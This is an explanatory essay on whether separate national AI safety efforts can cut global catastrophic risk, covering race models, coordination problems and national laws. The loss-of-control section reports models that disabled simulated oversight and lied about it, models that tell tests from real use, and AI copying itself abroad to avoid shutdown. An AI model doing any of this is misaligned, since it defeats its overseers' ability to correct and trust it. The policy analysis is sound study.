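# Can separate national AI safety efforts reduce global catastrophic risk?

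## What are national AI safety efforts, and when are they fragmented?

National AI safety efforts are the steps a single government takes to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. They include passing laws, setting up bodies to test new models, restricting who may obtain the models or the chips they run on, and preparing for emergencies. Most of this work concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models that can write, program, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability at the time, get the most attention.

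Few countries make such models, but nearly all use them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments requested at a 2023 summit, puts the American share of the notable AI models of 2024 at 64.5% and the Chinese share at 24.2%. A government's authority largely stops at its border, which raises the question of whether states acting separately can reduce the risk of a global catastrophe from AI, or whether they need to coordinate, meaning adjust their efforts to one another through common rules, shared information or joint work.

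### Global catastrophic risk, and three routes to it

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of harm severe enough to damage human well-being across the world, up to and including extinction. In a December 2022 statute, available on govinfo, the US Congress similarly defined it as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization" on a global scale. Congress reserved the term "existential risk" for outcomes that end in human extinction. Its examples of global catastrophic risks include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, and intentional or accidental threats from emerging technologies.

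The difference between the two terms affects how much anyone has to prove. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They warn that evidence for one step towards any of these outcomes is not evidence for the whole path. The claim that AI could badly disrupt the world is much weaker than the claim that it could kill everyone. The weaker claim is mostly enough for the argument about national efforts, because even a survivable disaster that struck many countries at once would raise the question of whether any one government could have prevented it.

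One route to such a disaster is misuse, in which a person, group or state uses AI to carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build a weapon. It is unclear how much this increases the danger. One recent trial found that AI gave substantial help with harmless stand-ins for the work, but earlier trials found little or none, and an attacker still needs equipment, materials and practical skill. Misuse is better established for cyberattacks, since criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations. In each case, the attacker, the company that built the model and the victims may be in three different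 countries. A contagious disease or self-spreading malware can then spread further, while a chemical attack stays more local and mainly the AI's advice crosses the border.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably stop or correct them. A report by Bengio and colleagues names three conditions for this. The system must be able to undermine control, it must tend to use that ability, and its deployment must give it the opportunity. Experts disagree widely on how likely this is. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal at all costs have disabled simulated oversight and then given false accounts of what they did. Using evidence from before December 2025, the same report concluded that systems of the time lacked the abilities for a real loss of control. That judgement is now dated, because the length of task that AI agents can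 complete had been doubling every seven months on average since 2019. By November 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was listing the escape of powerful systems from human control among the risks in its stock-market prospectus, according to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026). A system that could copy itself to rented computers could rent them abroad, where its home government has no power to shut it down. And since the same few models run in many countries, a fault in one model would appear in all the countries using it at the same time.

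AI could also set off a war or a crisis between states. An autonomous weapon might fire on the wrong target, or a government might strike first because it fears that a rival's lead in AI will soon be impossible to close. Such a crisis takes at least two states, so no government can remove the danger by restraining only its own forces. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that limits on military AI have to start with the United States and China, because no wider consensus is possible without them. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013, and Goldberg describes a recent setback in efforts to negotiate a binding treaty on them in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*.

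### What a state can do, and how far it reaches

Law is the broadest tool. A legislature can require developers to test their models, disclose what they find and report accidents, and courts can make them pay for damage. Such rules bind companies that operate in the country, and often foreign companies that want to sell there. They do not bind developers with no business in the country, and a company that dislikes them may move somewhere with laxer rules (regulatory arbitrage). Law is also slow. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. For example, some existing rules sort models by the compute (computing power) used to train them, but developers have since learned to improve results by using more compute while the model works on an answer.

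An AI safety institute, whatever its official name, is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The UK government announced the first one in the autumn of 2023. An institute can find problems that a developer missed or did not disclose, but only in the models it can access, and leading companies have more capable systems in-house than the ones they release. A clean result also does not prove much, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until after release.

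A country's spending on AI testing does not always match the number of models its developers release. The Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* ("How the two superpowers will tame artificial intelligence") reports a yearly budget of $15 million for the main American testing centre and nearly $90 million for the British institute. American developers released 59 notable models in the previous year, while British developers released one. Most models the British institute might want to examine therefore belong to foreign companies.

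Licensing goes further than testing because it lets a government refuse a release or restrict a model to vetted users. This works as long as the model stays on servers the developer controls, since the developer can then cut off a customer or withdraw the model. It works badly for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify them. Nobody can recall such a model after release, its safeguards are easier to remove, and an attacker can use it offline without monitoring. Theft of a model's parameters would have a similar effect. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing the parameters of American models, though he offers this only as a suspicion.

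A country that controls part of the supply of AI chips can use export controls to slow down foreign developers whom its laws don't reach. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes large numbers of these chips, which, unlike software, have to be manufactured and shipped. But smugglers can get chips past the controls, and the controls last only as long as politicians support them. Wiblin expects majorities in the new US Congress for "restoring and strengthening" the controls against China, which implies that they had weakened. Export controls also come too late for a model that someone has already trained and published.

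The remaining tool is incident response. After an accident or an attack, a government can gather reports, trace the cause, make the developer shut a system down and warn those at risk. This depends on learning of the incident, and a government has no right to be told about incidents in other countries. It can also prepare by hardening likely targets, such as power grids and hospital software. Hardening works whether the harmful model came from a domestic or a foreign company, but it is only a partial defence, because a country with well-protected computers can still import an epidemic that its neighbour failed to contain.

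### Three meanings of fragmentation

National AI safety efforts are fragmented when governments set rules, run tests and handle incidents separately, with gaps or conflicts between them. Complaints about fragmentation are common. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* describes AI governance as expanding but increasingly fragmented, and the non-profit Partnership on AI calls for clarity and alignment to avoid the harm that fragmentation might cause. The word covers at least three conditions, some worse than others.

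The most visible form of fragmentation is a difference in rules. One country may require tests before a release, another may ask only for a published safety plan, and a third may leave the matter to its courts. A company then has to satisfy several regulators, and Bengio and colleagues add that incompatible standards can make safety measures less effective. But different rules are not necessarily a problem. Kerry and colleagues see the overlap among many initiatives as a set of natural experiments, some of which will fail, and as insurance against a breakdown at any single point. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they list reduced experimentation among the drawbacks of international coordination, along with protracted negotiations and limits on sovereignty.

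Tests also miss things, so two institutes that examine the same model by different methods will probably find more problems than two that use the same methods. If every country adopts the same mistaken rule, no country can show that another rule would have worked better. Separate rules become a problem when a developer can choose the weakest one and still sell, or do damage, everywhere.

Missing information is a separate problem that identical rules would not fix. Suppose a government learns that a widely used model will, with the right request, help someone break into hospital networks, and tells nobody abroad. Every other country where people use the model has the same weakness and does not know it. Passing on a warning takes little effort compared with the harm it might prevent, so there is rarely a good argument for withholding it, unless attackers could learn what to do from it.

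A government often has no warning to share with other countries because safety information doesn't reliably reach it from developers in its own. In September 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but Delo points out that neither side has a reliable source of information to send through it. No US federal law requires developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. In China, several agencies share oversight, some lack technical capacity, and many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models.

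The third condition is missing participants, meaning a developer that no government supervises or a state that stays outside the arrangements others have made. In November 2026 the United Arab Emirates joined the United States and eight other countries in the San Francisco Declaration, a commitment to protect sensitive AI technology and infrastructure, as The National reported. Whether these ten countries are enough depends on which others are missing. A country with no frontier developer and no large data centres can stay out without adding much risk for the rest, at least until a company moves there. But where a single failure could hurt everyone, one unsupervised developer could still cause it, even if nine others are well supervised.

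States stay out of joint arrangements for different reasons. Goldberg finds that governments in the developed and the developing world disagree sharply about what makes AI dangerous, and a government that does not share a concern has little reason to join an arrangement to address it. China has another reason. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes its ambition to build alternative institutions for governing AI. Two sets of institutions could still protect people reasonably well if each supervised its own developers and warned the other of dangers. Without those warnings, neither side would know what was happening on the other.

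### The Bletchley Declaration and the answers on offer

The best-known official statement of the worry about states acting alone came from the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that many risks from AI are "inherently international in nature" and so best addressed through international cooperation. They named deliberate misuse and problems of control, expressed special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and acknowledged a potential for catastrophic harm, but did not mention war between states.

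The signatories at Bletchley also accepted that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances", so their call for cooperation did not require one set of rules. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to continue their meetings and research, but they created no body to enforce these promises.

Governments and researchers who accept that the risks are international still disagree about what follows.

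- **A common framework.** *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes shared testing tools and one international classification of risks, on the model of the scale that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear incidents.
- **Coalitions.** *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points on which AI researchers from around the world agree, holds that coalitions are often better placed to deal with AI risks than single companies or countries.
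- **A few powerful states.** Since the United States and China build most of the leading models, good rules in those two countries, or a bargain between them, might cover most of the danger.
- **A loose network.** Kerry and colleagues think that many overlapping bodies with no centre will adapt to a fast-changing technology better than a single authority could.
- **Waiting for a crisis.** Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only once a crisis has made the cost of inaction too great to ignore.

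## Why might separate national efforts leave the risk in place?

Economists have a standard explanation for why people overfish the sea and pollute the air even though almost everyone dislikes the result. The same reasoning gives the simplest argument that states acting separately will leave too much catastrophic AI risk in place. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A catastrophe from AI would harm people in many countries, including countries that had no part in causing it.
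2. A state that makes its developers more careful bears the full cost of doing so but gets only part of the benefit.
3. States decide mainly by their own costs and benefits.
4. Each state will therefore take fewer precautions than would be best for all of them together.

Economists call a side effect on outsiders an externality when whoever causes it doesn't have to pay for it. As a hypothetical example, suppose ten countries of equal size could each adopt a testing programme that costs $10 billion and prevents $30 billion of expected damage, spread evenly across all ten. A country acting alone would pay $10 billion to save itself $3 billion, so it would decline. If all ten acted, each would pay $10 billion and avoid $30 billion of expected damage, but every government could understand this and still decline.

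The argument is weaker for large countries. If one of the ten stood to suffer 40% of the damage, the programme would save it $12 billion, and it would go ahead alone. It would still refuse a $15 billion programme, although the world as a whole would gain from it. So the United States and China, which build most of the leading models, have a stronger incentive than small states to be careful, but a weaker one than the damage to the whole world would justify.

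The first premise holds for an epidemic or an AI system that copies itself abroad, but less well for a chemical attack. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review recent treaty proposals and find that researchers rely on this premise when they prefer international agreements to domestic regulation. Those researchers also argue that competition could lead states to neglect safety, and that checking compliance will require cooperation because the AI hardware supply chain is global.

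The second premise leaves out what a careful state gains at home. A laboratory accident would probably hurt its host country first, and customers prefer products that work, so domestic benefits alone justify a good deal of ordinary testing. The argument applies to the precautions that those benefits would not justify. The third premise is only roughly true. Governments sometimes do less than their own interest requires, because companies lobby them or because they underestimate the danger to their own citizens. Better information might persuade such a government to act on its own, so a treaty is not the obvious remedy.

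*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper written with AI assistance, lists five conditions that together make a coordination problem very hard to solve. There are several independent actors, their choices harm one another, each does better by being careless whatever the others do, all would prefer joint restraint to joint carelessness, and nobody can easily enforce an agreement. Dasdan argues that AI development meets all five conditions and is harder to coordinate than nuclear arms control was. The third condition, that each actor does better by being careless whatever the others do, is the most open to dispute. It does not hold in some of the race models below, and the problem is much easier to solve in those cases.

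### Weakest-link, best-shot and additive tasks

Protection against a global catastrophe is a public good: everyone benefits from it, whether or not they contributed. In the ten-country example, the total protection was the sum of what each country did. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that contributions can combine in other ways, and Scott Barrett applied the idea to global problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). For instance, smallpox was gone only when the last country with the disease stopped its spread, whereas a single country could deflect an asteroid for everyone.

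Like the smallpox case, containing dangerous AI systems is a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's protection depends mainly on the least careful participant. If nine states each have a 99.9% chance of containing a dangerous system in a given year, a tenth has a 90% chance, and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.999⁹ × 0.9, or 89.2%. That leaves a 10.8% chance of at least one failure that year. The table shows the effect of improving different states' chances.

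| Yearly chance that each state succeeds | Chance of at least one failure in a year |
|---|---|
| Nine states at 99.9%, one at 90% | 10.8% |
| Nine states at 100%, one at 90% | 10.0% |
| Nine states at 99.9%, one at 95% | 5.9% |
| All ten states at 99.9% | 1.0% |

Making the nine careful states perfectly safe would cut the annual risk by less than one percentage point, while bringing the tenth up to their current standard would cut it by almost ten. The gap is wider over ten years. If each year is also independent of the others, the chance of at least one failure in that time is 68% as things stand, 65% if the nine are perfectly safe, and 9.5% if all ten are careful.

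The independence assumption is false if several states run the same faulty model, but the first result hardly depends on it. If the nine careful states failed only in years when the tenth also failed, the yearly figure would be 10.0%, and if no two states ever failed in the same year, it would be 10.9%. The assumption that any failure is equally bad for everyone matters more. A careless state whose systems are not very capable may do little damage when it loses control of them, and other countries may be able to stop the damage from spreading. In the example, all ten states have truly dangerous systems to contain. That is not yet the case, though the spread of open-weight models could bring it closer.

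Weakest-link problems also give states different incentives from those in the externality argument. The nine careful states would gain far more from helping the tenth than from spending more on themselves, so they should be willing to pay for its engineers and security out of self-interest. This approach works if the tenth state is poor or inexperienced, but not if it is careless because it wants to overtake the others, since it will not want the help.

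Solving the alignment problem, which means finding a method that makes AI reliably pursue what its developers intend, is a best-shot task because one success can serve everyone. Separate efforts can help here. If ten states each had an independent 10% chance of finding a method, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 65%. But that requires ten different approaches, since ten teams copying one another would do little better than one. States are also tempted to wait for others to pay for the research, though a large country might gain enough from success to go ahead anyway.

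A solution then has to spread. States would have to be willing to share it with rivals, and developers would have to use it even if it made their models slower or more expensive. Getting everyone to adopt it would be another weakest-link problem, so a national research programme could succeed and still leave most of the danger in place.

Monitoring is closer to an additive task. Each government that looks for AI-assisted attacks and near-accidents and shares its findings adds to what all of them know, and no single government can provide all of that knowledge or ruin it. The simple externality argument fits best here because every contribution helps a little but mostly benefits others, so each government is tempted to read everyone else's reports without paying for its own.

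### How a race can reduce caution

All of this can happen without rivalry between states, but rivalry makes it worse if a careful state loses ground to a careless one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this situation, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

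The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the resulting disaster is equally bad for everyone. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity. Enmity runs from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The result follows from simple algebra when two teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader's safety level is s, its lead in capability is d and the enmity is e. To overtake, the laggard has to choose a safety level just below s − d, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − d. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The laggard gains nothing by overtaking as long as s − d is no greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving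 the laggard a reason to overtake, so it chooses a safety level of d/e, or 1 if d/e exceeds 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.5, the laggard could win with a level just under 0.3. That would give the laggard a payoff of almost 0.3, compared with 0.25 if it let the leader win. Halving the enmity to 0.25 raises the leader's safety level to 0.8. If neither rival has a lead, neither takes any precautions unless enmity is zero.

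Only the comparisons in Armstrong and colleagues' model are informative about real AI. The percentages are not, because the model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. In the model, the race is always safer when there is less enmity between teams, or when skill matters more than cutting corners. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous. For example, if capabilities range from 0 to 1, enmity is at its maximum and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. This is a reason to worry about many separate national programmes to build advanced AI, rather than many separate national safety rules.

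The most surprising finding of Armstrong and colleagues concerns information. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. A team in that position can't tell whether a small cut in safety would win the race, so it has less reason to make one. If teams do know their own capability, learning the rival's can raise or lower the risk. With private information, where each team knows only its own capability, a team cuts corners on safety when it is weak, so a badly unsafe winner is likely only if both teams are weak. With public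 information, where both capabilities are known, the danger comes from close races. These are more common than races between two weak teams when capability varies a lot, which makes public information the more dangerous of the two. When enmity is low and capability varies little, as in the right-hand column, public information is safer.

### What changes when luck, time and trust come in

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. It uses a number called decisiveness to represent how reliably better performance leads to victory. If one state's performance is 0.2 ahead of the other's, it wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 88% of the time when decisiveness is 10. As decisiveness grows without limit, luck disappears and the results become those of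 Armstrong and colleagues.

Luck makes states more careful, since sacrificing safety would gain them an advantage that may not matter. It also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge. In the main numerical example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge is riskier only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, it is safer because states that learn they are far behind compete less hard, and this outweighs the corner-cutting by states that learn they are close.

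The race to build the first atomic bomb fits the idea that more decisive races are more dangerous. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible. Spending rose steeply, and the Americans went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller was still slightly worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had also gone to war with Germany in the meantime, so greater enmity could explain this behaviour too.

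Emery-Xu and colleagues also take examples from the Cold War. In 1957, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile programme. The Americans believed they were behind and built missiles quickly. In 1961, they learned that they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Secrecy made that race worse. By contrast, the space race began after the public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the Americans that a close rival was slightly ahead. These cases illustrate the model well, but they don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

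The race model has so far assumed that only the winner's precautions affect the chance of disaster. If the loser also runs dangerous tests along the way, its precautions matter too, and each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, as in the externality argument. When both states' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, the safety level that states choose falls by as much as 45%. Real AI development looks more like this version, because a company can have an accident without being first.

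Falling behind doesn't always make a state reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deciding when to deploy a risky technology. In the model, the laggard holds back until it has caught up with the leader if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if the laggard is not very capable.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) doubt that states need to race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. Advocates of an American race believe that the first state to have superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both beliefs for the sake of argument and point out that they make the race itself extremely dangerous.

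If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, China or Russia would have reason to attack an American project before it was finished. An AI that could overwhelm the world's armies would also be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it. The few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as foreigners, which might end the democracy the project was supposed to defend.

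Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. In a trust dilemma, a side wants to race only if it expects the other to. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will do the same.

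That threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 9 and a joint race 5, the race would still be a trust dilemma, but a state would need to be 83% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. Cooperation can therefore be hard even in a trust dilemma. If racing alone were worth 12, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma, and a state would do better by racing even if it fully trusted its rival to hold back.

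Katzke and Futerman also show how a state could sensibly choose to race despite knowing the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build one. An agreement that lowered the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse the decision, provided the government wants only to avoid the worst outcome. A government that wanted the wealth and power of winning for their own sake might race anyway.

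*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models self-interested countries choosing between a complete pause and a race that carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. It treats the winner's advantage as a separate variable, ranging from nothing to winner-takes-all, so losing to a rival need not be as bad as losing control of AI. In this model, self-interest can push countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. But the 15% is an assumption, and a government that put the risk at 1% could decide differently.

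In most of the models so far, each side makes one choice, but real competitors watch each other and respond over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line, in which two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that ends all profits. A firm can either race at full speed or pace itself by staying level with what safety research can handle.

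The result depends on how dangerous a race would be. If the danger is low, racing is the only stable pattern. If it is high, constant racing can't last, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. In between, it is stable for both firms to race or for both to pace themselves, and their expectations of each other decide which happens. In one numerical example of this middle case, two firms that start level earn 0.40 each (in units of their starting profit) if both pace themselves and 0.345 if both race. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.340. That is only 0.005 less than if both race, but it is enough to keep both firms racing when each expects the other to race.

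A more dangerous technology is therefore easier to restrain in this model, as long as the firms recognise the danger. Faster safety research also helps, because it lets careful firms grow faster. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide new models before releasing them can cheat and build a lead before its rival notices. In much of the middle range, the firms can sustain pacing only if the delay before release is short enough.

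This is compatible with the finding that knowledge of rivals can be dangerous, because the two kinds of knowledge have different uses. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team chooses only once, so learning how capable its rival is can only help it decide how much to skimp on safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm learns whether its rival is still holding back and can return to racing if the rival has stopped. Two governments could therefore reasonably want to know whether the other has started a large training run but prefer not to know exactly how well the resulting model performs.

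Monitoring a rival isn't always enough, though. In an earlier model, where stopping is permanent, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds the possibility that the rival is a fanatic who will never stop. When the danger is so great that each firm would prefer to stop at once if the other did too, firms that trust each other very little race until disaster comes. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or race until disaster, and better monitoring can at first make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop.

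### What the evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports

Leaders of AI companies describe their situation as a trust dilemma. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh report that he answered "I think so". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", and neither man offered to stop first.

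In September 2026 Amodei went further and called on the industry to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support, according to Fudenberg and Koh, and over 1,300 computer scientists asked Washington in a public letter to back international work on the tools for a slowdown. They asked for tools because a company that wants to slow down but cannot check on its rivals is in much the same position as one that doesn't want to.

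These statements are weaker evidence than they seem. A company that says it would pause if everybody else did gives up nothing as long as the others won't, and a company that secretly preferred to race would have every reason to say the same. Critics of the call also warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the companies already in front. It would be better evidence if a company gave up something valuable before it knew what its rivals would do, though its reason would still matter. A developer that halts training to fix a fault after an accident is protecting its own systems and customers, which is consistent with the externality argument. This doesn't show that it would accept a lasting disadvantage for the sake of people elsewhere.

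Direct evidence on how people behave in such races is scarce. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the prediction that laggards are the ones who cut corners. An idealised experiment can show that this pressure exists, but the results may not carry over to cabinets and company boards, which have advisers, legal constraints and much more to lose than study participants. Dasdan offers the war in Ukraine as proof that competition overwhelms good intentions, since both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. This is an odd comparison for catastrophic risk, because an army doesn't risk destroying itself by building more drones, and in the models the fear of a shared disaster is what makes restraint possible.

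Economic competition may be enough to cause a race even without a decisive military prize. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while trying to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most mental work. Once the market is large enough, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Fragmentation makes this worse in the model, but it seems to mean more firms sharing a fixed pool of resources. The finding therefore supports having fewer competitors, but doesn't show that ten national safety laws are more dangerous than one.

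Two facts about AI in 2026 suggest that the race will not be easy to escape. First, companies keep unreleased systems in-house, and this kind of hidden progress makes pacing hard to sustain. Second, most of these race models assume that everyone knows the danger, but experts still disagree about loss of control. If one government believes that the risk is high and another believes that it is negligible, the first may offer restraint, but the second will have no reason of its own to accept it, even if each can see clearly what the other is doing.

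## What do national regimes cover, and what falls between them?

If states act mainly in their own interest, their AI laws should create many duties to their own authorities and few to anyone abroad. The laws of late 2026 fit that prediction fairly well. The table compares legal requirements for frontier developers in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, China and Japan. It leaves out voluntary promises and rules on privacy, copyright or bias. California has its own row because it has gone further than the federal government.

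| | Must someone test a model before release? | Are internal-only models covered? | Must developers report serious incidents? | Can the state stop a model? | Is there a duty to anyone abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | No | No | No AI-specific duty | No AI-specific power | No |
| California | No fixed test, but large developers must follow their own published plan | Yes, through regular risk summaries | Yes, to the state's emergency office | No, only fines | No clear duty |
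| European Union | Yes, the developer | Mostly not | Yes, to the EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Yes, within the EU market | Not outside the EU |
| United Kingdom | No | No | No AI-specific duty | No AI-specific power | No |
| China | Yes, for many public services, mainly for content | No | Yes, for cyber incidents, to Chinese regulators | Yes, within China | No |
| Japan | No | No | No AI-specific duty | No, only investigation and advice | No |

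### Testing before release and inside the company

The EU has the strictest testing rule for catastrophic risk. Its AI Act (2024) requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations does. A code of practice explains how to comply and names four risks to examine: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most leading Western developers signed the code, but Meta refused in 2025 and must show by other means that it complies with the act.

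An EU developer runs these tests itself and does not need official permission to release the model. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, including the control of power and water supplies, have been postponed until at least December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

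California relies on disclosure. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, and follow it. The state can fine a company for breaking its plan, but an undemanding plan is quite easy to follow.

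California's definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than the EU's list but more precise. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed in one of a few ways, such as by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. These thresholds are far below a global catastrophe, which is sensible because a law that applied only to global catastrophes would apply too late.

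China's compulsory assessment covers different dangers. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (2023), a company must assess a public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, and file it with the authorities. The technical standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, most of them kinds of forbidden, discriminatory or infringing content. A model could probably do well on this assessment and still be good at finding weaknesses in another country's hospital software. Chinese officials have also published a safety framework that discusses weapons and loss of control, but it is not binding.

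Britain, by contrast, has no law requiring anyone to test frontier models, but its AI Security Institute tests many of them for help with weapons, cyberattack skills and signs of loss of control. Developers give it access by agreement and could stop. The UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. The American testing centre and the Japanese institute also depend on agreements with companies. A legal duty to test is therefore a poor guide to how closely anyone examines catastrophic risk, but it matters when a company would rather not give testers access to its model.

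This is why the powerful models that companies keep in-house, which can still reach the internet, are a weak point. California requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risk from internal use and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The EU's code covers the development of models that a company intends to sell, but the EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A model that stays inside the company also generally falls outside the act, unless the company needs it to provide a service to others or its use affects people's rights. China's measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China.

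### Reporting an incident and stopping a model

California and the EU both require developers to report serious AI incidents, but mostly after something has gone badly wrong. California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. Its reportable incidents include a catastrophe as defined above, and a loss of control or theft of model parameters that causes death or injury. Even if no one is hurt, an incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

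If life is in imminent danger, California's reporting deadline falls to 24 hours, and the developer must tell an appropriate authority with jurisdiction. That authority could conceivably be foreign, though the law doesn't require this. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar but gives developers 72 hours to report. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so either law might be short-lived.

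The EU defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code's reporting deadlines range from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health. A report to the AI Office can reach authorities in other member states, which partly solves the cross-border problem among the EU's 27 countries.

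China's deadlines are shorter. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report a major cyber incident within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure. But these rules were not written for AI, and the duty falls on whoever runs the affected network, so they don't help if only the AI's developer knows about the attack.

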